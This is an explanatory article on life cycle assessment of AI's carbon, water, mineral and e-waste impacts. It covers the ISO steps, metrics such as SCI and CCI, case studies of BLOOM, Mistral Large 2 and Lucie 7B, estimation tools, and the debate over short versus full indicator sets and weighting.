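# Assessing the carbon, water, mineral and e-waste impacts of AI together: the frameworks and their trade-offs

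## How a life cycle assessment puts different impacts side by side

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardised method for adding up the environmental impacts of a product or service from mining to disposal. Manufacturers have long applied it to goods such as packaging, and researchers, companies and public agencies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The equipment AI runs on emits greenhouse gases, consumes water, uses up metals and ends up as electronic waste (e-waste).

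The review *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) covers 61 works on AI's footprint from 2019 to 2025. Most of them concentrate on energy use and carbon emissions, and far fewer give figures for water, materials or disposal. A choice that lowers carbon emissions can raise another impact, and a life cycle assessment that covers several impacts is the usual way to find out whether it does.

### From the mine to the scrapyard

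*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, lists the materials in an ordinary data-centre server. The server weighs about 15.8 kg, including 12.3 kg of iron and its alloys, 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper, 60 g of tin and 1.2 g of gold. The mass of each metal is a poor guide to the damage it causes. Small-scale gold mining alone releases more than 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year worldwide. AI servers need more copper and aluminium than ordinary servers because their chips run hotter and draw more current, but manufacturers do not disclose the exact lists of materials.

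The next stage is the chip factory, where turning a silicon wafer into processors takes more than 1,000 steps and a great deal of electricity, often from fossil fuels. Etching relies on fluorinated gases that warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, and these make up as much as 80 to 90% of a factory's direct emissions. A single large plant can use 38 million litres of water a day, though much of it is later discharged as wastewater. Schön and colleagues report that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC withdrew 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged 71 billion. The difference, 34 billion litres, is roughly its water consumption, the water it withdraws and does not return to its source, mostly because it evaporates.

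Servers then go into a data centre, and the building has its own footprint. Schön and colleagues cite one estimate of about 3,800 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for a hall of 8,650 square metres. But that footprint is spread over some 20 years and a very large number of requests, and construction accounts for less than 5% of emissions in Google's assessment of its own AI chips.

Running the servers takes electricity, and the power plant that generates it emits carbon and often evaporates water. The data centre needs further electricity for cooling, and many sites evaporate water to shed heat. Two ratios describe how well a site does this:

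- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy of the data centre divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 1.2 kWh for every kWh that reaches its servers.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water the site uses on its own premises divided by the same computing energy, usually in litres per kWh.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE) cover only the data center site. A data center can have a PUE of 1.2 on either coal or wind power, and WUE leaves out the water that the power plant evaporates.

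When operators retire the hardware, some of it goes to recyclers, who recover part of the metal, and the rest goes to landfill, incinerators or informal workshops.

Assessors divide this chain into embodied impacts and use-phase impacts. Embodied impacts come from extracting materials for the hardware and from making, shipping and disposing of it. Use-phase impacts come from running the hardware, mainly from electricity and cooling. Plociennik, Watjanatepin, Van Acker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the word "use" causes confusion. AI developers often take it to mean inference, when people put questions to a finished model. In an LCA it refers to the use of the hardware, so the use phase also includes the electricity for training a model.

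Carbon emissions and water consumption come mostly from the use phase, while mineral depletion comes mostly from manufacturing. For Large 2, a language model from the French developer Mistral AI, training and inference produced 85.5% of the greenhouse gas emissions and 91% of the water consumption, according to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create*. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI training, and analysed its metals. When they assessed the training of BLOOM, an open language model, manufacturing accounted for 85% of the mineral and metal depletion, while the use phase accounted for about 87% of the climate impact. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that covers five kinds of impact across seven life cycle phases, treats energy first on the grounds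 that most other impacts derive from it. The BLOOM figures suggest that mineral depletion is an exception.

### The four steps

Two international standards set the procedure, with ISO 14040 giving the principles and ISO 14044 the requirements. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the 2006 editions of both, with later amendments, as current. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality has published identical drafts of ISO 14040, as *DBNS ISO 14040:2006* (2023), and of ISO 14044, as *Environmental management* (2025). A study goes through four steps, and assessors often return to an earlier one when better data come in.

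**Goal and scope.** Assessors first decide what the study is for and what it measures. The functional unit is the service to which they attribute the impacts. In ISO 14040's example, a comparison of paper towels with a hot-air dryer counts the impacts per pair of hands dried, because a kilogram of paper can't be compared directly with a cubic metre of hot air. In AI the unit may be one training run or one answer. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* gives totals for developing Large 2 and using it for 18 months: 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent, a unit of mineral depletion. For one answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the company's figures are 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent and 45 mL of water, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

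The scope also sets the system boundary, which is the list of processes and equipment an assessment includes. Mistral AI's figures per answer leave out the user's phone or laptop. Falk and colleagues included only the GPU card and its electricity, leaving out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. If the data centre had a PUE of 1.2, adding the overhead that PUE measures would raise the electricity in their study by a fifth. ISO 14044 allows assessors to leave out a process only if doing so does not significantly change the overall conclusions, and they must state and explain the omission.

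The second step, the inventory, lists the materials, energy, emissions and waste flowing into and out of the system. Training BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour). Falk and colleagues assumed that each GPU drew 400 watts, which gives 432,000 kWh of electricity.

The hardware is harder to count, because a card works on other jobs before and after. The study has to give each job its share, a step that the standards call allocation. The calculation is:

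active GPU-hours per card = lifespan in hours × share of that time in use

embodied impact of a training run = (embodied impact of one card ÷ active GPU-hours per card) × GPU-hours of the run

A card that lasts three years in full use supplies 26,280 hours, so BLOOM's run took up the equivalent of about 41 cards' entire working lives. Falk and colleagues put the embodied carbon of one card at 141 kg of CO2 equivalent, or 5.4 g per GPU-hour and about 5.8 tonnes for the run. The 141 kg is within the range of 60 to 150 kg across eight graphics cards in *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, a study from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. But if the cards stood idle half the time, each useful hour would carry twice the embodied carbon.

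In the third step, impact assessment, assessors sort the list of flows, which can run to hundreds of lines, into impact categories. Each category covers one kind of environmental harm and has its own unit. A flow can belong to several categories. Nitrogen oxides from a power plant, for example, contribute to both smog and acidification. Assessors then multiply each flow by a characterisation factor, which converts it into the category's unit. Suppose a gas-fired plant emits 1,000 kg of carbon dioxide while powering a training run, and the pipelines that feed it leak 2 kg of methane. Over a hundred years, a kilogram of methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so the factor is 30 and the total is 1,060 kg of CO2 equivalent. The European Commission's Environmental Footprint method provides such factors for 16 categories.

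The compulsory part of the calculation ends with a profile of one number per category, in incompatible units. ISO 14044 then lists four optional steps, including normalisation and weighting. Normalisation divides each impact by a reference amount to put them all on one scale. Falk and colleagues divided BLOOM's results by one person's yearly share of an estimated ecological limit, and got the equivalent of 53 people's shares for climate change and nearly 100 for particulate matter. Another reference, such as the emissions of an average person today, would give different numbers and might rank the impacts differently. Weighting multiplies the normalised impacts by factors that express how much each is taken to matter. With weights of 0.7 for climate and 0.3 for particulates, BLOOM scores about 67; with the weights swapped, it scores 86. Under ISO 14044, the weights are value choices, and assessors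 should keep the unweighted results available beside the score.

In the last step, interpretation, assessors check which stages dominate, how much the result depends on their assumptions and whether it answers the question they began with. Falk and colleagues varied the power draw between 300 and 500 watts, and the climate result moved between 75% and 125% of the original. Shortening the life of the cards from three years to one roughly tripled the figure for cancer-related toxicity. The carbon result for BLOOM therefore depends mostly on the electricity assumptions, while the toxicity result depends mostly on how long the cards last.

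### Flows and impacts

Published tables in AI assessments often put counts next to the outputs of models. Kilowatt-hours, litres and kilograms of scrap are flows, which someone can in principle read off a meter or a scale. Climate change, depletion and toxicity are impacts, which an assessor obtains only by applying characterisation factors. Those factors rest on a scientific account of what happens after a substance is emitted or an ore is mined. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assesses the development of the speech model Moshi, has four indicators. Primary energy and water consumption are totals of what the system took in, while global warming potential and abiotic depletion potential (a measure of mineral use relative to scarcity) come from models.

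Mistral AI's figure of 660 kg of antimony equivalent counts a gram of a scarce metal far more heavily than a gram of iron, so it is not the mass of metal the model used up. Its figure of 45 mL of water per answer is a volume, and is not adjusted for how dry the place the water came from is. ISO 14044 warns that the quality of indicators varies between impact categories, partly because some environmental mechanisms are more complex than others. Warming by a known gas, for example, is a much simpler mechanism than the poisoning of a river by a mixture of metals.

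E-waste normally has no impact category of its own in an LCA. The assessment applies its factors to elementary flows, which pass between the system and nature without human processing in between, and a discarded server still has to be processed by a recycler or landfill. The assessor therefore follows the server there and enters what escapes from the furnace or landfill under climate change, toxicity and other categories. A study can report the kilograms of e-waste separately, next to the profile. For BLOOM this count would be small, about 62 kg for 41 cards at 1.5 kg each, excluding the servers around them. Adding that mass to the toxicity result as a further harm would count part of the same burden twice.

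This treatment is only as reliable as the data on disposal. Falk and colleagues attribute about 35% of one card's freshwater ecotoxicity to its end of life. They expect the true figure to be higher, because LCA databases cover legal disposal but omit the informal dumping and burning that is common worldwide. A low end-of-life impact may therefore reflect either clean recycling or missing data on what happens to the scrap.

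### Burden shifting

Burden shifting means reducing impacts in one category or life cycle stage while increasing them in another. ISO 14040 gives the need to detect it as a reason for covering the whole life cycle and all the relevant impacts in one study. In a simple example with invented figures, a data centre's computing equipment will use 1 million kWh from a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 equivalent and evaporates 1.5 litres of water per kWh. The operator can cool the site by evaporating water or with dry coolers, which use more electricity.

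| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total electricity (kWh) | 1,150,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Carbon (tonnes CO2 equivalent) | 460 | 540 |
| Water consumed on site (m³) | 1,500 | 0 |
| Water consumed at power plants (m³) | 1,725 | 2,025 |
| Total water consumed (m³) | 3,225 | 2,025 |

Evaporative cooling saves 80 tonnes of carbon compared with dry cooling but uses 1,200 cubic metres more water. An operator who looked only at carbon would choose evaporative cooling without seeing the extra water use. The water figure also depends on where the study sets its boundary. Dry cooling saves 1,500 cubic metres on site, but power plants use 300 more, so a study that counted only the data centre's own water use would overstate the saving.

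The table does not settle which option is better, and assessors take four main approaches to such results. Some report a few indicators, typically carbon, water and minerals, that people can measure and act on. Others publish the full set of impact categories side by side and let the reader compare them. A third group normalises and weights the categories into one combined score, as the French association Green IT did with 16 indicators in *Impacts environnementaux de l’IA dans le monde* (2025). A fourth group compares each impact with an ecological limit, such as the planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on human pressure on nine Earth-system processes.

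## The case for reporting a few indicators

The argument for a short list of one to five indicators is mainly practical. Developers can calculate the figures now from data they hold or can estimate, and a buyer with no training in LCA can understand them. A profile of 16 categories is little help to a ministry choosing among ten models if specialists have produced it for only two. Many companies already find a single indicator difficult. *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma* (Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by the consulting group Capgemini in which 64% of companies called AI's energy consumption too complex to measure.

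An assessment that reports only a few impacts can still cover many life cycle stages. The position paper *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) criticises existing estimates because many cover only one component of an AI system's resource use. An assessor who reports only carbon can meet that criticism by counting the hardware's emissions from mining to disposal.

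### Carbon alone

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed a formula for the carbon emissions of software, Software Carbon Intensity (SCI). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) ÷ R

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, M is the software's share of the embodied emissions of its hardware, and R is the functional unit. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day on 500 kWh, its grid emits 400 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh, and its daily share of the emissions from making its servers is 20 kg. The electricity emits 200 kg, the total is 220 kg, and the score is 0.22 g per answer. Carbon offsets do not lower the score, so an operator can lower it only by using less electricity, using cleaner electricity or getting more work out of the hardware. But SCI is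 a rate, so if each answer emits 10% less and users ask twice as many questions, the score improves while total emissions rise by 80%.

Google's engineers built a similar measure for chips. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assesses five versions of the tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres, from mining to disposal, assuming a working life of six years. It uses electricity readings from machines in service, because a chip's power draw varies a good deal with its workload. Its metric, compute carbon intensity (CCI), is the grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per 10^18 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations used in AI computing.

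| | TPU v4i (2020) | TPU v6e (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied emissions (g per 10^18 operations) | 114 | 38 |
| Electricity, with credit for Google's clean-power purchases (g) | 346 | 118 |
| Electricity, at the average of the grids Google uses (g) | 929 | 316 |
| Total with the credit (g) | 460 | 156 |
| Total without the credit (g) | 1,043 | 354 |
| Emissions of one chip over six years, with the credit (kg) | 1,552 | 2,833 |

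CCI improved threefold between the two chips, however one counts the electricity. Schneider and colleagues also corrected for how busy each chip had been, since idle machines still draw power. This cut the newer chip's gain from 74% to 66%. CCI is therefore a sound way to compare chips.

CCI is less dependable as an absolute figure. Multiplying the number of operations in a training run by the CCI estimates its emissions. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, which gives 107 tonnes of CO2e on the TPU v4 with the credit for clean-power purchases and about 247 tonnes without it. CCI also shares a weakness with SCI, as the last row of the table shows. Each new chip emits nearly twice as much over its life, but the metric falls because the chip does far more work.

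Neither formula reflects the trade-off between evaporative and dry cooling, because evaporative cooling improves both scores however much water it uses. Most advocates of a short list therefore want it to include water and minerals too.

### Three indicators: AFNOR and Mistral AI

AFNOR, the French standards body, published a method for AI in June 2024. AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, or AFNOR SPEC 2314, came out of six months' work by more than a hundred contributors, at the initiative of the French ecology ministry. Only that working group approved the text, so it does not have the standing of a French national standard. The group sorted indicators into three levels of priority:

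- high: climate change, depletion of minerals and metals, and primary and final energy use;
- medium: water, acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation;
- low: toxicity to humans and to freshwater life.

The group gave high priority to the categories for which public data exist, and added water because recent studies had pointed to potentially large use by AI. These levels therefore do not rank the harms. An assessor with little time who follows the group's advice would start with the impacts that can be calculated.

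For an AI system, AFNOR sets the functional unit as one year of service and calculates the impact as *ax + b + cy*. Here *a* is the impact of one request, *x* the number of requests in the year, *b* the fixed impact, including initial training, *c* the impact of one retraining, and *y* the number of retrainings. For example, a system that handles 50 million requests at 1 g each, with 20 tonnes for initial training and two retrainings at 5 tonnes each, has an annual impact of 80 tonnes, or 1.6 g per request. Developers have to count abandoned training runs, and they should use the carbon intensity of the local grid rather than that of their supply contract.

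The method also makes a short list easier to check. According to the ministry's English summary of AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), a supplier who publishes figures must state the scope of the assessment, the methods and database used, the location of the computing and whether an outside party reviewed the work. A buyer can then see whether two suppliers' figures are comparable, which matters because AFNOR regards such assessments as valid only for comparing systems.

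Mistral AI followed this method in its assessment of Large 2, published in July 2025. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, and Resilio and Hubblo, two firms that audit the environmental impact of digital services, reviewed it. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* describes an assessment that runs from hardware manufacturing through training to inference. Mistral AI used the local grid's carbon intensity to calculate emissions from all significant electricity use, including cooling and ordinary processors, and reported three indicators. The last column of the table below divides the total by the figure for one answer.

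| | Total to January 2025 | One 400-token answer | Answers needed to equal the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20,400 t CO2 equivalent | 1.14 g | 17.9 billion |
| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL | 6.2 billion |
| Minerals | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg | 4.1 billion |

Mistral AI says the total covers 18 months of usage, but it released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the period probably includes development.

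The last column allows a rough check on how much of the total came from answering questions. If the figures per answer hold for the whole period, users received at most the equivalent of 4.1 billion answers, because that many would account for all the minerals. Those answers would emit about 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the carbon, so at least three quarters of the carbon came from other stages. Training is the obvious candidate.

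Press accounts disagree on how to read Mistral AI's chart of impacts by life-cycle stage. TechSpot attributed 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water to training and inference together, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* assigns the same percentages to training alone. Carbone 4 names electricity for training and inference as the main source of emissions, which favours TechSpot's reading.

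Mistral AI's published summary of the study gives no electricity use, number of GPUs, data centre locations, number of answers or margin of error, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or work out how the results would change on another grid. Mistral AI proposed requiring developers to report the impacts of training and of one answer, but leaving the ratio of inference to life cycle impacts optional. It did not state that ratio for Large 2. The company calls the study a first approximation, mainly because nobody has published a reliable inventory for GPUs.

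The figures also age quickly. In October 2026 Mistral AI launched a successor, described in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. The company's rule of thumb from the Large 2 study, that impacts grow roughly in proportion to model size, is hard to apply to the new model. Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only 49 billion are active, whereas all 123 billion of Large 2's were. By the rule, Large 4 should have about eight times the impact of Large 2 if all parameters are counted, but less than half if only active ones are.

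### Assessments and tools that others can run

A French study of a much smaller model has the opposite strengths. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) also uses AFNOR's method, and it publishes nearly all its inputs. A French consortium trained Lucie 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. The training took 574,564 GPU-hours at 36.7 g of CO2 equivalent each, or 21.1 tonnes in total. The hourly rate includes a share of the emissions from manufacturing chips, storage, power equipment and cooling equipment. Because French electricity emits only 21.7 g per kWh, manufacturing, together with some refrigerant leaks and diesel, accounts for 46% of the annual footprint of the GPU partition that trained the model.

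Léobet and colleagues put on-site water consumption at 76 m³, but this figure needs correcting, based on their published inputs. It equals 5% of the water that the whole supercomputer evaporates in a year, whereas Lucie used 5% of the capacity of one partition, which draws 47% of the machine's electricity. Allocating the water by electricity use would give about 36 m³. They also leave out the water that power plants evaporate, for which they cite 0.86 litres per kWh. Lucie's run took roughly 520,000 kWh, so including it would add some 450 m³, several times the on-site amount. They listed mineral depletion as an indicator but postponed calculating it to a second version, and they did not commission an outside critical review.

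Studies like these need access to the machines, but estimation tools don't, and the case for reporting a short list of indicators relies heavily on those tools. *MLCA* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024) presents a free program that estimates carbon, mineral depletion and primary energy from the hardware, the hours of use and the country. The program takes its server model from Boavizta, a French non-profit that publishes open data on digital equipment, and adds an estimate for graphics cards based on chip area and memory. It spreads the manufacturing impacts over a six-year life at 85% use.

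The program estimates the impact of training BLOOM at 59 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 1.2 kg of antimony equivalent. Manufacturing accounts for a quarter of the carbon and almost all of the minerals. Morand and colleagues could check only the carbon result, because nobody had published a mineral figure for an AI system. Their estimate of 330 kg of CO2 equivalent for one A100 card is more than twice Falk and colleagues' 141 kg.

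In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, the same team (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) applied the program to the database of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. For GPT-4 they estimated 57 million GPU-hours, 32.8 GWh, 15,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 300 kg of antimony equivalent. Across the models, carbon emissions and mineral depletion both rose exponentially from 2012 to 2025. Carbon emissions still rose when they simulated electricity that became 25% cleaner every year. The study is the best evidence that a short list of indicators can cover many models, and nobody has produced a comparable trend for toxicity or particulates.

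Only 234 of the database's 897 entries, or 26%, contained enough information to calculate even these two indicators. Where Morand and colleagues had to guess, the errors could be large. They estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published estimates of 50 to 80, because they assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. They ask developers to publish eight items, including the type and number of cards, the training time and the location of the data centre, which would let anyone run the calculation.

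Desroches and colleagues at Capgemini designed their assessment for companies that buy AI. They use five indicators, which are carbon, mineral depletion, primary energy, electricity and scarcity-weighted water use. Manufacturing data come from NegaOctet, a French LCA database for digital equipment. They modelled a hypothetical large company with 100 uses of AI, whose annual impacts came to 3.9 GWh, 2,480 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 160,000 m³ of water and 0.76 kg of antimony equivalent. Hardware manufacturing accounted for 5% of the carbon, nearly 30% of the water and 89% of the minerals. The company would therefore cut its carbon by buying cleaner electricity, but to reduce its mineral use it would have to get more work out of fewer servers. They left out the training of the underlying models because they could not tell how much of it to assign to one customer.

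A buyer who wants a figure for a single request can use EcoLogits, an open-source library maintained by the non-profit GenAI Impact. Its formula has the same structure as SCI, as *Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (2026) sets it out. It assigns each request a share of the server's manufacturing emissions equal to the fraction of the server's life that the request takes up. Organisers of a research conference used the tool to estimate the emissions from generative AI in the papers they received. Etalab's *Environmental footprint* documents its use in a French government gateway to language models, where the inputs are the model's total and active parameters, the length of the answer, the response time and the country of the data centre. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, chose EcoLogits partly because it handles closed models from companies such as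 OpenAI and Anthropic. The parameter counts for those models are estimates, and any error in them affects every indicator.

*Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (2026) describes a browser-based calculator from McGill University in Montreal. In its simplest mode, the calculator needs only the type of GPU, the running time and the location. It reports energy, carbon, water and the share of renewable electricity, and grades each job from A to E. In one example, a university group with eight GPUs uses 1,900 kWh a month at a PUE of 1.4. The group cuts its emissions from 665 to 450 kg by moving jobs to hours when the grid is cleaner, without using less electricity. The grade is easy to understand, but it depends only on carbon. A job earns an A if its emissions per unit of work are among the lowest 15% in a reference set, so a laboratory could earn an A at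 a site that evaporates a great deal of water.

| Method or study | Indicators | Stages covered | Data source | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI | Carbon | Hardware manufacturing and use | The operator's electricity and hardware records | Any software operator |
| CCI, Schneider and colleagues | Carbon | Mining to disposal, including data centre construction | Google's own measurements | Google; others for estimates on its chips |
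| Large 2, Mistral AI | Carbon, water, minerals | Hardware manufacturing, training, inference | Company data, mostly unpublished | Readers of the results |
| Lucie 7B, Léobet and colleagues | Carbon, on-site water | Data preparation and training, with hardware | Supercomputer records, published | Anyone can check it |
| MLCA, Morand and colleagues | Carbon, minerals, primary energy | Hardware production and use | Boavizta, chip specifications | Researchers who know their hardware |
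| Desroches and colleagues | Carbon, minerals, water, primary energy, electricity | Hardware production, fine-tuning, inference | NegaOctet, public figures on models | Companies with several uses of AI |
| EcoLogits | Carbon, minerals, primary energy, electricity | Hardware production and inference | Model size, often estimated | Anyone who sends requests to a model |
| McGill calculator | Carbon, water, electricity, renewable share | Hardware life cycle, training or inference | User's entries, live grid data | Any researcher |

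### From a prompt to three figures

Most of these tools perform the same calculation. Desroches and colleagues publish enough factors to work through it for one chat answer, generated in an American data centre by a medium-sized model such as Llama 70B, an open model from Meta.

1. Estimate the electricity of the computing equipment. For this answer it is 1.55 Wh.
2. Multiply by the PUE to include cooling and other overheads. With a PUE of 1.15, the site draws 1.78 Wh.
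3. Work out the hardware time. The study counts in virtual GPUs, which are slices of a physical card, and each draws 50.1 watts. The answer therefore takes up 1.55 ÷ 50.1 = 0.031 hours of one virtual GPU.
4. Multiply the site's electricity by the factors for the American grid: 547 g of CO2 equivalent, 18.6 litres of scarcity-weighted water and 22.1 micrograms of antimony equivalent per kWh.
5. Multiply the hardware time by the manufacturing factors: 1.93 g, 0.659 litres and 9.84 micrograms per hour.
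6. Add the two results for each indicator.

| | Carbon (g CO2 equivalent) | Water (mL, scarcity-weighted) | Minerals (micrograms of antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.975 | 33.2 | 0.039 |
| Hardware manufacturing | 0.060 | 20.4 | 0.305 |
| Total | 1.035 | 53.6 | 0.344 |

The data centre also evaporates about 0.3 mL on site, which the water total omits because that volume still needs weighting for local scarcity.

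On the French grid, at the 21.7 g per kWh that Léobet and colleagues use, the carbon figure falls to about 0.1 g, a tenth of the American figure. The mineral figure hardly changes, since nearly 90% of it comes from manufacturing. A buyer who saw only the carbon figure would conclude that switching grids had removed most of the answer's footprint.

The carbon result is close to the 1.14 g that Mistral AI reported for an answer from Large 2, but Mistral AI's mineral figure of 0.16 mg is more than 450 times as large as the mineral result here. Differences in model size and answer length cannot explain such a gap when the carbon figures nearly agree. Mineral estimates also vary widely per GWh of electricity. The fictional company in Desroches and colleagues' study depletes 0.2 kg of antimony equivalent per GWh, while Morand and colleagues estimate 9 kg for GPT-4's training. A buyer can reasonably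 compare carbon figures from two of these tools, after checking the grid assumptions, but should compare mineral figures only if they come from the same tool.

### What a short list leaves out

Critics of the short list object that it omits real harms. None of the tools and studies in the table above has an indicator for toxicity or fine particles, and none reports e-waste. These omissions matter most far from the data centre, where people live beside mines, coal plants and scrap workshops. They also mean that an operator judged on carbon, water and minerals gains nothing from keeping old servers out of informal workshops, because the published figures would not change.

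Defenders of the short list reply that longer lists rely on weaker data. Morand and colleagues say they stopped at carbon and minerals because good, recent and open data on the toxicity and water use of digital equipment are missing, and data on disposal are lacking too. Carbon figures are more reliable because most of the inputs come from electricity meters and published grid factors, and the gases involved are well understood. A toxicity figure printed beside a carbon figure looks equally reliable, so a buyer may pick the worse model because of a database error. For disposal, AFNOR suggests stating in words whether the owner will reuse the equipment, resell it, donate it or send it to an approved recycler.

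The reply is strongest on toxicity, where the gaps are in the disposal data, which Falk and colleagues also found inadequate. It is weaker as a defence of the usual three indicators, because mineral depletion would fail the same test. Even the conversion factors for minerals differ. Morand and colleagues count a kilogram of copper as about 0.02 kg of antimony equivalent, while Mistral AI gives 0.000000161 kg, more than 100,000 times less. To be consistent, anyone who excludes toxicity because the data are poor should either exclude mineral depletion too or report it with a wide margin of error.

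Some indicators are omitted for reasons other than poor data. Fine particles come largely from burning fuel to generate electricity, and all these tools already estimate electricity use. Léobet and colleagues judged particles, acidification and ionising radiation marginal for Lucie, which was trained on France's mostly nuclear grid, but they calculated none of them. Falk and colleagues calculated particulate matter for BLOOM, which was trained on the same French supercomputer, and found that its impact was well above that of climate change when both were measured against ecological limits.

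## The case for reporting the full set of impacts

The particulate result for BLOOM illustrates why many LCA practitioners distrust short lists of impact categories. An assessor who leaves out a category because it is probably small won't find out if it is actually large. These practitioners therefore calculate every relevant category and publish the results side by side without adding them together.

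Supporters of reporting the full set of impacts worry mainly about burden shifting, where reducing one impact increases another. Suppose an AI company moves its training from a grid that runs on gas to one that runs mostly on nuclear power. Its carbon emissions fall sharply, but its contribution to ionising radiation rises, because uranium mining and the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle release radioactive material. The rise may be too small to matter, but someone who sees only carbon, water and minerals can't judge that. A combined score can also hide the rise, because a fall in another category can offset it. If the score is 100 before and after the move, either little changed or two large changes cancelled out.

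### The sixteen categories

The European Commission wants companies to use its Environmental Footprint (EF) method to understand their products' impacts and inform consumers about them. It rates the model behind each of the method's 16 impact categories as satisfactory (level I), in need of some improvement (level II) or to be used with caution (level III). Models labelled "interim" are the best available but not yet mature.

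The table gives version 3.0 of the method, as Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026) list it in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the French edition of ADEME's GPU study.

| Impact category | Unit (eq = equivalent) | Underlying model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | kg CO2 eq | IPCC 2013, over 100 years | I |
| Ozone layer depletion | kg CFC-11 eq | World Meteorological Organization, 1999 | I |
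| Fine particles | disease incidence | Model recommended by the UN Environment Programme, 2016 | I |
| Acidification | mol H+ eq | Accumulated exceedance | II |
| Eutrophication, freshwater | kg P eq | EUTREND | II |
| Eutrophication, marine | kg N eq | EUTREND | II |
| Eutrophication, land | mol N eq | Accumulated exceedance | II |
| Ionising radiation | kBq U-235 eq | Human health effect model, 1995 | II |
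| Smog (photochemical ozone) | kg NMVOC eq | LOTOS-EUROS | II |
| Human toxicity, non-cancer | CTUh | USEtox | III |
| Human toxicity, cancer | CTUh | USEtox | III/interim |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | CTUe | USEtox | III/interim |
| Land use | points | LANCA soil quality index | III |
| Fossil fuel depletion | MJ | Abiotic depletion (CML) | III |
| Mineral and metal depletion | kg Sb eq | Abiotic depletion (CML) | III |
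| Water use | m³ world eq | AWARE | III |

Eutrophication is the over-fertilising of water or soil, mainly with nitrogen and phosphorus. Comparative toxic units estimate extra cases of human disease (CTUh) and harm to freshwater species (CTUe).

Carbon, water and minerals make up the usual short list, but only carbon has a level I model. The models for mineral depletion and scarcity-weighted water use are at level III, as are those for the toxicity categories that defenders of short lists leave out as unreliable. Fine particles also have a level I model, but none of the short-list tools reports them. A list chosen only for model quality would therefore start with carbon and fine particles and put minerals near the end.

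The levels describe only the model that converts a flow into an impact, not the data that go into it. Fossil fuel depletion is at level III even though operators can measure their electricity use accurately. Poor data can add to the error from a weak model. ADEME reports that when the GPU study replaced estimates with measurements from a dismantled card, the carbon result changed by less than 2% and some others, notably minerals, by up to 33%.

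Ratings also change between editions, so anyone who quotes a level should name the edition. For example, the telecoms standards body ETSI reproduces an older set of European ratings that puts mineral depletion at level II and fine particles at II/III.

### Why ISO restricts weighting

ISO 14044 sets its strictest conditions for what it calls a comparative assertion. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 14044:2006* (2009), an identical edition, defines this as a claim that one product is environmentally better than, or equal to, a competing product with the same function. An AI company that advertised its chatbot as greener than a rival's would be making one. If it wants to support the claim in public with an LCA, it has to meet these conditions:

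- use a sufficiently comprehensive set of impact categories;
- compare the products category by category;
- analyse how sensitive and how uncertain the results are;
- leave out weighting altogether.

Even then, the impact results can't be the only basis for a claim of overall superiority.

The standard's reasoning, set out in the Bahamian edition, BBSQ's *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025), is that weights come from value choices, not science, so different organisations can rank the same products differently from the same results. Suppose chatbot A emits 10% less carbon than chatbot B but has 10% more toxicity. Each company could choose weights that put its own product first and publish a number that looks scientific. A customer who sees the two categories separately knows that choosing A means accepting more toxicity and choosing B means accepting more carbon. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text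 also warns generally that there is no scientific basis for reducing LCA results to a single figure.

The US standards institute NIST applies the rule in BEES Online, its tool for comparing building products. The tool offers several weighting schemes to help users interpret results, but NIST directs anyone making an environmental claim to use the unweighted results.

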